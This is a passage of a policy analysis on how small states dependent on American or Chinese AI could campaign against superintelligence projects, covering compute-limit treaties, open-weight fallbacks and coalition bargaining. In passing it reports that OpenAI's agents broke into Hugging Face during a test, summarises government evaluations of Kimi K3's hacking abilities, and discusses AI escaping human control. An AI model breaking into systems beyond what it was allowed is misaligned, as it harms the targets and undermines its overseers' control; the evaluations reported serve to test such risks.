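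The limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10^22 operations. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 beforehand. Runs above 10^24 would be illegal, as would using more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further.

These limits are low. At the efficiency assumed in the draft, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take two years to perform 10^24 operations, but a frontier cluster of 100,000 would take less than three hours. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit.

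Those models could all stay in use, partly because nobody can recall the ones people have downloaded. Data centres could keep running existing services such as ChatGPT, as long as any cluster larger than 16 H100s was in a declared and monitored facility. The body overseeing the agreement could exempt medical technology and self-driving cars from the training limits. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

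Most small states' projects would be allowed under these rules. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. A government could therefore fine-tune a foreign model with 70 billion parameters on about 240 billion tokens before reaching 10^23 operations, though it would need the inspectors' approval well before that. Training a national model from scratch would be harder. The larger version of Switzerland's Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the same rule, that is 6.3 × 10^24 operations, about six times the limit. The Swiss could keep using it but could not train a successor of the same size without an exemption.

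Small states would also have little say. The United States and China would be the first members of the executive council, each with a veto, and countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy AI chips. Small states would therefore keep their AI on terms set by their two main suppliers. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published alongside a book on the danger of superintelligence, would have given them more say. Every member had a vote in a general conference, and ten of the council's fifteen seats were reserved for elected members.

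### Present benefits and future ones

The Institute's researchers admit that their agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities". This is awkward for a campaign among small states, because most of the benefits they hope to get from AI haven't arrived yet. Laos's new strategy runs to 2035, and under the agreement the country would spend those years with general models not much better than today's.

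How much Laos would lose depends on how much of the expected growth requires future models. Some could come from using current models more widely, since most Lao clinics and farms have barely started using them. But developers tend to stress what future models will do. In an October 2024 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a best case in which AI far more capable than that year's helps poor countries' economies grow by 20% a year. A finance minister who believes this will think a ban on superintelligence would stop the country from catching up with richer ones, even if the ban carefully exempts existing AI.

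However, a halt would make small states less dependent. A downloaded model goes out of date because somebody trains a better one. If nobody did, a country could run the same model for years without falling behind, and a supplier that cut it off would do much less damage. Attackers would not get stronger models either, so a ministry would have less need of the newest model to defend its network. A small state that worries mainly about being cut off therefore has a selfish reason to want a halt.

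### One business with two purposes

Superintelligence projects are harder to separate from ordinary AI while both are running. The same company trains the next model and serves the current one, often on the same kind of chip in the same data centre. A single model can also be a frontier system and a school tutor.

Inspectors could probably tell training from use, at least with the methods of 2025. Chips training a model have to exchange far more data with each other than chips answering customers' questions do. Inspectors could therefore limit chips to connections that are fast enough to run a model but too slow to train one.

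A state can condemn superintelligence projects and keep the AI it uses only if using that AI is safe. The draft agreement rests on a judgement from August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to do much of the research leading to superintelligence. If models could do that research, inspectors would have to monitor how people used them as well as how developers trained them. The judgement is now more than a year old, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. That was hacking rather than AI research, but it shows that a model can do serious harm after training. Controls on use would directly affect ministries and hospitals.

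Income from today's models also helps developers pay for the next ones, but small states contribute very little of it. The whole budget of Estonia's AI Leap is less than half a percent of the billion dollars that Woodward and Rogoyski expect a frontier training run to cost. Whether Estonia keeps using these models would therefore make no noticeable difference to a project's pace.

A treaty could still turn these payments into a legal problem. The nuclear ban treaty forbids its members to assist anyone in a prohibited activity. If drafters copied that rule into a ban on superintelligence, a lawyer could argue that a government buying ChatGPT subscriptions was helping to finance a banned project. The drafters could prevent this by stating that buying ordinary AI services does not count as assistance. Developers would no doubt still point out that the governments criticizing them also buy their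 services.

### Why reactors are easier to separate from bombs

Governments have kept nuclear power separate from nuclear weapons for decades, partly because the uranium used in each differs in a way that can be measured. In natural uranium, about 0.7% of the atoms are of the type that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can take a sample and measure its enrichment. The draft agreement cites the agency's more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals as a precedent for monitoring data centres.

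Civilian and military nuclear programs are harder to separate than those percentages suggest. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors and for bombs, and a country that has made reactor fuel has already done more than half of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. Reactors also produce plutonium, and India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Keeping the two apart has always depended on inspectors and on governments willing to act on what the inspectors find.

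AI lacks even an imperfect physical line of this kind. Uranium enriched to 4% is no more able to explode now than it was in 1970, but the same number of training operations produces a much more capable model each year. The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^25 operations today would need only 10^24 in about two years. The Institute's researchers would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they would limit operations instead. They would also ban research into more efficient training, which would otherwise soon make the limit ineffective.

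A campaign may not need such precision, because people can condemn a project without measuring it. A company that says it is pursuing superintelligence is an easy target. But it can stop saying so, and the US government has now made the word "superintelligence" much less useful for identifying such companies.

### When all AI is "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in place of "artificial intelligence". Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that the new term covers everything that an existing legal definition counts as AI, including any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. A program that recommends films would qualify. Existing laws keep the old term for now, but Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to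 call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that the president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new one.

US officials have started calling AI "super intelligence". When a reporter asked whether AI might have caused a nationwide halt to flights in November, the homeland security secretary replied, "We call it 'SI' around here" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). The secretary may have been half joking, but two days later the Bureau of Industry and Security announced its new export rule as a measure on "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers", by which it meant ordinary AI hardware. The State Department's website describes Pax Silica, a supply-chain initiative, as the department's main effort on Super Intelligence.

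A resolution to ban superintelligence would therefore sound like a call to ban the whole industry, as the US government officially uses the term. The order spells it as two words and writers outside the government usually spell it as one, but the two sound the same when a delegate reads the text aloud. American diplomats would presumably understand what the sponsors meant, but they could still tell companies and voters at home that a group of foreign governments wanted to outlaw American technology.

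Americans do not agree on the new meaning of "superintelligence". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that California's government will keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, expects Congress to reserve "SI" for models at or near actual superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders has called on Congress to ban superintelligence, plainly using the word in its older sense. A small state could point out that it uses the word as Sanders does.

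Putting a definition in the text would be safer. Both of the Institute's drafts define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No government could easily claim that this describes its chatbots or chip exports, but every developer would also deny building such a thing. The drafts therefore presume that anyone who trains above the limit without permission is trying to build superintelligence, which brings back all the difficulties of choosing a limit.

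### Whether a supplier state would accept the distinction

A government deciding whether to punish a small state could ignore even a perfect definition of superintelligence projects. New Zealand hoped to keep its alliance with the United States while barring nuclear weapons from its ports, but the United States treated the two as inseparable. It did, however, keep trade out of the dispute.

The Trump administration's objections to AI governance do not seem to depend on how narrow a proposal is. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that governments should avoid new international structures that could hold back innovation, Wiley reports. He might object more to a narrow resolution that created an inspectorate than to a broad one that created no new body. Trump has also called people who still say "artificial intelligence" the enemy,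 which suggests that careful wording would do little to persuade him.

But Washington also wants customers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security says the United States is committed to promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate business. That gives officials a reason not to punish a state that condemns superintelligence but keeps buying American AI. A diplomat defending a resolution could also quote Trump himself, who said in passing in early December that the technology "might be too super" at times and called for a little care.

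### Three possible targets

A campaign could condemn all frontier training, training above a fixed amount of compute, or projects that risk the loss of human control. A small state would give up very different things depending on which campaign succeeded.

| Target | What a small state would keep | What it would forgo | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frontier training | Existing models and specialised systems | General models more capable than today's | Threatens the leading companies' whole business |
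| Training above a fixed limit | Existing models and new ones below the limit | At 10^24 operations, even new models the size of Apertus; at 10^27, only the very largest | The limit must fall as training methods improve |
| Loss of human control | Every system that people can control | Possibly nothing | Nobody can reliably test for it before training |

Condemning all frontier training would be the clearest position, but it would also require small states to give up the most. They would lose the future models they expect to make them richer, and improvements in medicine and cyber defence, though they would become less vulnerable to a supplier cutting off their access. Suppliers could also call this position hostile more easily than any other, because leading companies compete by training the next model.

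A numerical limit on training compute lets governments choose how much AI to give up. The European Union already presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risks. A limit of 10^27 would have allowed every known model trained by mid-2025, so it would have affected few small states at first. But if the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the limit would have to drop to 10^24 in a little over six years to block the same abilities. A government that joined because the limit didn't affect it would find that it prohibited more and more of the models it wanted to use, unless members also agreed to restrict research that reduces the compute needed.

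A small state would give up least by opposing the loss of human control, because it could go on buying every new model that people could control. Some industry leaders share the worry. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has written that people could hardly stay in control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", Giella reports. By this he means AI that keeps making itself more capable without limits. But a campaign would not shame the industry much if developers could join it. Finland and Norway already lead a call for human control of the most advanced models, and developers can answer that they want the same thing.

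Campaigners could make this target harder to evade by putting the burden of proof on the developer. They would condemn any project that aims to exceed human abilities in all areas until independent scientists agree that people can control the result. The Future of Life Institute's statement proposes a similar condition. A small state could then keep its present AI and get better models from any developer that met the condition. If none could meet it, the state would lose nearly as much as under a ban on all frontier training, but it would not know this when it signed.

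## What could make criticism cheaper for small states?

A supplier that wants to punish a critic can ignore even a carefully worded resolution, so criticism becomes less risky only if punishment is less likely or does less damage. Speaking in a large group could make punishment less likely, and a fallback or a second supplier would limit the damage. These measures could help many small states criticise frontier AI projects, but they do least to protect access to the newest models.

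### An illustrative sum

Suppose a government speaks out when it expects the benefit to exceed the probability of punishment multiplied by the loss. The following numbers are invented only to show how the parts of this calculation affect each other.

A small state values a successful campaign against frontier AI projects at $10 billion because success would reduce the risk of catastrophe. It believes its own voice raises the chance of success by one in ten thousand, which is worth $1 million. Its ministers value the praise they expect from voters and neighbours at another $1 million, so the total benefit of speaking is $2 million. Losing American AI would cost the country $100 million, and its diplomats see a 20% chance that Washington would punish anyone over the campaign.

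If the state speaks out alone, it has a 20% chance of losing $100 million, an expected loss of $20 million, so it keeps quiet. If sixty states speak out and Washington can punish only three of them, chosen at random, each state's chance of punishment falls to 20% × 3/60, or 1%, and its expected loss falls to $1 million. If a Chinese supplier could replace half of what the state would lose, the expected loss would halve in both cases.

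| Situation | Chance of punishment | Loss if punished | Expected loss | Does it speak for a benefit of $2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, one supplier | 20% | $100 million | $20 million | No |
| Alone, second supplier replaces half | 20% | $50 million | $10 million | No |
| One of sixty, one supplier | 1% | $100 million | $1 million | Yes |
| One of sixty, second supplier replaces half | 1% | $50 million | $0.5 million | Yes |

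With one supplier, speaking out becomes worthwhile once more than thirty states take part, and with two suppliers, once more than fifteen do. On these numbers, a second supplier would halve the group needed, but it still would not be worthwhile for a state to speak out alone.

Acting as a large group could easily fail to protect small states, though. A campaign by sixty states would probably annoy Washington more than a speech by one. If Washington were certain to punish three of the sixty, each would face an expected loss of $5 million, and all of them would keep quiet. Washington might also punish the whole group. Export rules that sort countries into groups make this easy, since officials can add sixty names to a list almost as quickly as one. Each state's chance of punishment would then be 20% again, however many had spoken. The main deterrent to punishing the whole group would be commercial,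 because American companies would lose sixty customers and China might gain them.

A supplier also wouldn't pick its targets at random. Punishing a small market costs little, so Washington might pick its three examples from its ten smallest customers. Each of those ten would face a 6% chance of losing $100 million, an expected loss of $6 million. But a state that buys very little AI also has less to lose. If punishment cost it only $20 million, its expected loss would be $1.2 million and it would still speak out.

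The estimate of the benefit is harder to defend than that of the loss. One in ten thousand is a generous estimate of how much a single small state adds to a stigma. If the true figure is one in a million, the state's criticism is worth $10,000, and praise would be almost its only reason to speak. A state that speaks early may have more influence because others might follow it, but it also gets the least protection from the group.

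Governments can avoid the risk of speaking first by speaking at the same time. The leaders of twenty countries did this when they backed Finland and Norway's call at its launch, so no government had to speak alone for long. A campaign for a ban could collect promises privately and publish them only once it had, say, forty.

### What an open-weight model could replace

A state that can run a good model on its own machines has less to lose if it is cut off from foreign AI services. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a useful test of how good such a fallback could be. Its custom licence lets other organisations run it on their own infrastructure, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

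British and American government testers examined Kimi K3's hacking abilities that month. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got through 17 of the 32 steps on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The network had no active defenders, and the testers had deliberately included a way through it.

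The testers also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model gets credit for each stage it completes in turning a known flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

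Those gaps matter to a government that wants help defending its networks, but the results are very weak evidence of how well Kimi K3 would translate a document or teach algebra. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* suggests that national AI plans may depend on separating uses for which "good enough" AI will do from those that need frontier AI. Most of what small governments do with AI today seems to need only "good enough" AI.

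The open-weight fallback has also been improving. AISI, the British testing body, compared two earlier open-weight models with closed ones on short hacking tasks and simulated networks. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the gap between them shrank during 2026.

Most small states could afford to run Kimi K3 domestically. The model is about 1.56 terabytes, and one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips can barely run it. For regular service to many users, Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, according to Northflank, a cloud company. At Woodward and Rogoyski's price for large clusters, 64 chips would cost about $2 million to $3 million, less than the pilot year of Estonia's school programme. A small buyer might pay more per chip, and would also need electricity, spare machines and staff. These extra costs partly explain why Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate for serving a whole government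 and its critical infrastructure is much higher. They add tens of millions a year for people who can test and operate the models, and finding those people may be harder than finding the money.

The chips would still be American. Estonia and Fiji could buy 64 of them without a licence under the November rules, but Laos could not. A state that wants this protection should therefore buy the chips before it starts campaigning.

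Small states could also share computers. Apertus, Switzerland's open model, runs on computers that public institutions and companies have pooled in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia (Taipei Times, 2025). A user's question might go to any of them. Amazon is one of the contributors, so part of the pool could still be subject to American law, but a supplier would find it hard to shut down the whole pool at once.

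### Could the suppliers restrict open models?

Neither American nor Chinese suppliers can easily recall a model that people have copied. Woodward and Rogoyski compare open-weight models to strong encryption, which the United States treated as a munition in the 1990s and restricted for export. Researchers published the methods and programmers shared the code, and Washington had largely dropped the restrictions by 2000. The comparison fits existing models, but it applies poorly to future ones because somebody has to pay for the next training run and then decide to give away the result.

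Beijing could stop that, and its October proposal would require permission for some transfers. Washington could also interfere, and in July 2026 it was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. The Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, asked the government to preserve American developers' access to these models. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued publicly that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose best models are closed, were making the opposite case to officials that week.

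An American restriction could stop American cloud companies from hosting a model, and Washington could ask its allies to do the same, but this would not delete a copy already in Tallinn. Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to keep lawfully obtained copies, along with the machines to run them, rather than count on downloading a model when they need it. Chatham House warns that relying on open models such as DeepSeek's and Meta's can also be a form of dependence.

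A fallback that preserved four-fifths of what the imaginary state gets from American AI would cut its loss from $100 million to $20 million. The state would still expect to lose $4 million by speaking alone, twice what it would gain, but it would need only six companions instead of thirty. Four-fifths is plausible for a state that uses AI for schools and office work, but much too high for one that wants the newest models to defend its banks or expects future models to transform its economy.

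### Using one supplier against the other

China is already offering itself as an alternative to the United States. On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping promised cooperation on AI across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). China would probably welcome a small state that fell out with Washington, which gives Washington some reason to treat critics gently.

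But the welcome might depend on what the critic says about Chinese projects. A government that has just lost its American supplier would badly need to keep its Chinese one, so it would be tempted to condemn OpenAI and leave out Moonshot. Governments that rely on the United States would be tempted to do the reverse. The result could be two one-sided campaigns, each of which the accused country could dismiss as its rival's propaganda.

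A campaign against only American projects might even help them. American developers often justify their speed by pointing to China, and that argument would sound more convincing to American voters if the only governments attacking the projects were those that relied on Chinese AI. Such a campaign might hurt an American company's reputation in Vientiane, but it seems unlikely to do so in Washington, where the decisions are made.

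Small states could criticise both countries in the same text, with signatures from customers of each. Estonia would risk offending Washington and Laos would risk offending Beijing, and neither could rely on the other supplier for protection, because the text would criticise both. Signing as a group would still offer them some protection, and each supplier would hear the complaint from a friendly state. A second supplier therefore makes it less risky to criticise one country's projects, but helps much less with a campaign against frontier AI in general.

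Keeping two suppliers is also difficult. In a study of how countries can gain some control over AI, Chatham House says that mixing American, Chinese and European systems can make all three sides suspicious, especially in defence and critical infrastructure. Countries also need skilled staff to make the systems work together and to avoid becoming locked into one. Chatham House thinks the approach suits countries such as Singapore and Japan. Fiji might find it easier to accept depending on one supplier.

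The suppliers may also become less generous. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that a government which expects advanced AI to bring military victory will guard its best systems closely, even from third countries. Both suppliers would then offer outsiders only their second-best models, and outsiders would gain little by threatening to switch suppliers. This is most likely to happen when superintelligence seems close, which is also when a campaign would be most urgent.

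### Who holds the bottlenecks?

A country that makes something the AI suppliers cannot do without could answer a threat with one of its own. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC is the largest maker of chips designed by other firms, including Nvidia. South Korea and Japan supply memory, materials and equipment. These countries could delay frontier AI projects by refusing to sell.

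None of them is small. Switzerland, Austria and Singapore have companies that supply the chip industry, but none has as much control over it as ASML. Most small states have no such companies and cannot quickly create them. Vietnam, with about a hundred million people, is trying to raise its share of the world's chip testing and packaging from 1% to 8% over ten years, according to *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026). Even an 8% share would be too small for Vietnam to delay other countries' chip supplies.

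In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht takes a broader view of bottlenecks. He recommends that countries look for a sector that stands between progress in AI and its real-world effects, and build their economic and foreign policy around it. A few small states might manage this in, say, shipping or finance, but they would also have to keep control of the sector. Chatham House calls Britain's failure to keep DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for over $500 million, a major strategic loss.

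Some small states have another kind of leverage. The American military tests missiles at Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands and cannot easily move the range. The Marshallese government could interfere with testing there if the United States cut off its AI, but it would risk its defence and much of its budget, which matter more to it than access to chatbots.

Even the strong bottlenecks give limited leverage. If the Netherlands or Taiwan withheld its products, the United States and China would hurry to develop their own, and might succeed within several years. The countries that hold bottlenecks also do not seem eager to use them against frontier projects. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are all under the American nuclear umbrella, so they have even more reason than Fiji to avoid a fight with Washington. They would probably use their leverage to get better access to the best models.

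MIRI, the institute behind the draft agreement to halt superintelligence, argues that a ban can work without every country joining if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Small states could add votes and legitimacy to such a coalition, but other members would have to control the chips, factories and cloud access.

### A treaty with penalties

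The proposed middle-power treaty, with its joint penalties, is the most ambitious attempt to make criticism less risky for small states. Governments that signed would not have to impose any penalties until the members together accounted for 20% of the world's output and population. Supporters expect that once the treaty was in force, its trade restrictions would make membership more attractive as the group grew. Eventually the United States or China might join to isolate the other.

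The population threshold would be difficult to meet. The European Union and Japan together have about a fifth of the world's output but only around 7% of its people. The treaty would need India or several other very populous countries, and their governments are among those most eager to get rich from AI.

The trade restrictions are a more serious objection for a small state. The treaty's limits on AI services from non-members would at first apply to both main suppliers. The imaginary state feared a 20% chance of losing its American AI, but if it joined this treaty, it would certainly have to give up some of that AI. A government would accept that only if it thought superintelligence was an extreme danger, or if other members could sell it something nearly as good.

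Washington could also press members one at a time, offering a good deal to the first to leave. The treaty could impose heavy penalties on deserters, but these might deter small states from signing. The plan's supporters accept that it requires governments to be deeply convinced of the danger. They also concede that economic penalties may not be enough once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach, because it would accept huge temporary losses for a chance of total victory.

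A treaty that only condemned the projects would require far less of small states and could start with far fewer of them. It would also put much less pressure on the suppliers.

### When would a cut-off matter most?

The value of each remedy depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and his co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, sort possible futures by how fast the frontier advances and by the "frontier premium", their term for the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. They wrote for middle powers, but their four scenarios also help show when a small state could bear the consequences of criticising.

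| Scenario | Speed of progress | Gap to cheap alternatives | Cost of a cut-off to a small critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Low, since a downloaded model does nearly as well |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Low at first, but the state needs a steady supply of new open models |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | High, though the state has time to find substitutes |
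| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Very high, and rising |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds advanced systems that others cannot copy, and the United States restricts access to them. The paper describing this scenario argues that a country's best hope may be to hold something that makes Washington reluctant to cut it off. It also finds that such leverage is useful in almost every future, which is discouraging for states that have none.

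Small states would therefore have the least to lose from criticizing frontier projects when open models are nearly as good as closed ones. But a campaign would then have more targets, because many companies in many countries could be close to superintelligence. In Chokepoint World, a campaign would have only a few projects to condemn, but small states would have the most to lose by condemning them.

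Small states can't choose which of these worlds they will face, but they can act before they find out. If forty governments made a promise together while open models were good, they would find it easier to keep that promise later than to make it then.

### Bargaining together, or helping one side

Brookings proposes that middle powers bargain together. It argues that none can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that Europe, Japan and South Korea could jointly keep enough capacity and bargaining power to have a real choice of supplier. They would make binding promises to buy from one another and keep their systems portable, so that a customer could move its work to another provider without starting again. Estonia and Malta could take part through the European Union, but Fiji would need an invitation.

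A government that could switch AI suppliers within weeks would have less to fear from publicly criticizing one. But this plan is meant to protect access to AI, and its leading members would probably not want to use their new bargaining power to campaign against the suppliers.

Other proposals go further in that direction. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that states without frontier models face a choice between dependency and weakness, and suggests that they build such models together. Leicht makes a similar case in *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*. States that did this would have much less to fear from Washington or Beijing, but they would also own a frontier AI project, so they could hardly condemn other frontier projects as shameful.

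Forethought, a research nonprofit, gives nearly the opposite advice. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence and thinks middle powers should help the United States beat China in return for continued access to frontier AI. To gain bargaining power, these countries would host data centres, invest in the leading companies and keep siding with China a credible option. If the United States still refused them access, they could sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead.

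Criticism comes much later in this plan. Middle powers would ask for a pause only if they saw the United States heading for total dominance, and would also demand a superintelligence designed to refuse to crush them. In effect, Forethought accepts that dependent countries cannot campaign against their supplier now and hopes they can gain enough influence to restrain it later.

That might be sensible for Britain or Japan, but it offers little to small states, which have no chip-industry exports to withhold. Forethought suggests that the more a country uses frontier AI, the more it would hurt companies to cut it off. This is true of Japan, but even if everyone in Malta subscribed to ChatGPT, losing them would barely affect OpenAI's revenue. The main thing a small state could offer Washington is diplomatic support, which on this subject would mean withholding criticism.

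The plan also delays the demand for a pause until the United States needs its allies least. Forethought admits this problem with its other late demand, which concerns the design of superintelligence, and says that middle powers should start pushing for that one early. The same reasoning suggests that they should ask for a pause early too.

### When dependence becomes a reason to campaign

Dependence makes criticism riskier for small states, but it could also give them more to gain from speaking out. A government may object to superintelligence because it fears that a supplier would control the technology, even if it were safe.

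*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes a strategy called the Vassal's Wager, in which a weaker country allies itself with one superpower and hopes that superpower wins the AI race. The country loses if its patron comes second, if the AI escapes control or if the race ends in a major war. Even if none of this happens, it has no recourse against whatever its patron then decides to do. On this view, a small state that keeps quiet to protect its access to AI only delays losing it, and may later lose far more.

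If the imaginary state in the illustrative sum expected to lose its independence unless the campaign succeeded, it might value success at $200 billion instead of $10 billion. Its one-in-ten-thousand contribution would then be worth $20 million, and the praise would bring the total benefit to $21 million, just enough to make it speak alone. However, many small states already live beside neighbours that could overrun them in a week, so they may find the prospect of American or Chinese dominance less shocking than a British or French official would.

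If a supplier actually cut a small state off completely, it would have nothing left to threaten to withdraw, and the state could criticize it freely. Nicaragua and Eritrea, which are under American arms embargoes, already have little American technology to lose, but their criticism would do little to shame anyone in Washington.

Most governments that lose something want it back, though, and this gives them a reason to avoid offending whoever took it away. Norway and Mongolia both became more careful after China punished them. The June cut-off led France and India to ask for more access to American models. They were angry about being left out, and a supplier can ease their anger by letting them back in.

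Fear of domination would be harder to ease by offering benefits. Giving a worried government early access to a supplier's next model does not limit what the supplier might do with the model after that. The supplier could promise to respect other countries' independence, or even build that promise into the AI, as Forethought proposes. But Forethought concedes that outsiders would find this very hard to verify, because they would have to know that nobody could later retrain the system or switch it off.

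This fear could also unite customers of the two suppliers. Estonia may worry more about a Chinese superintelligence, and Laos about an American one. Both could sign a text condemning the American and Chinese projects, and each could privately tell its own supplier that it was mainly concerned about the other's project.
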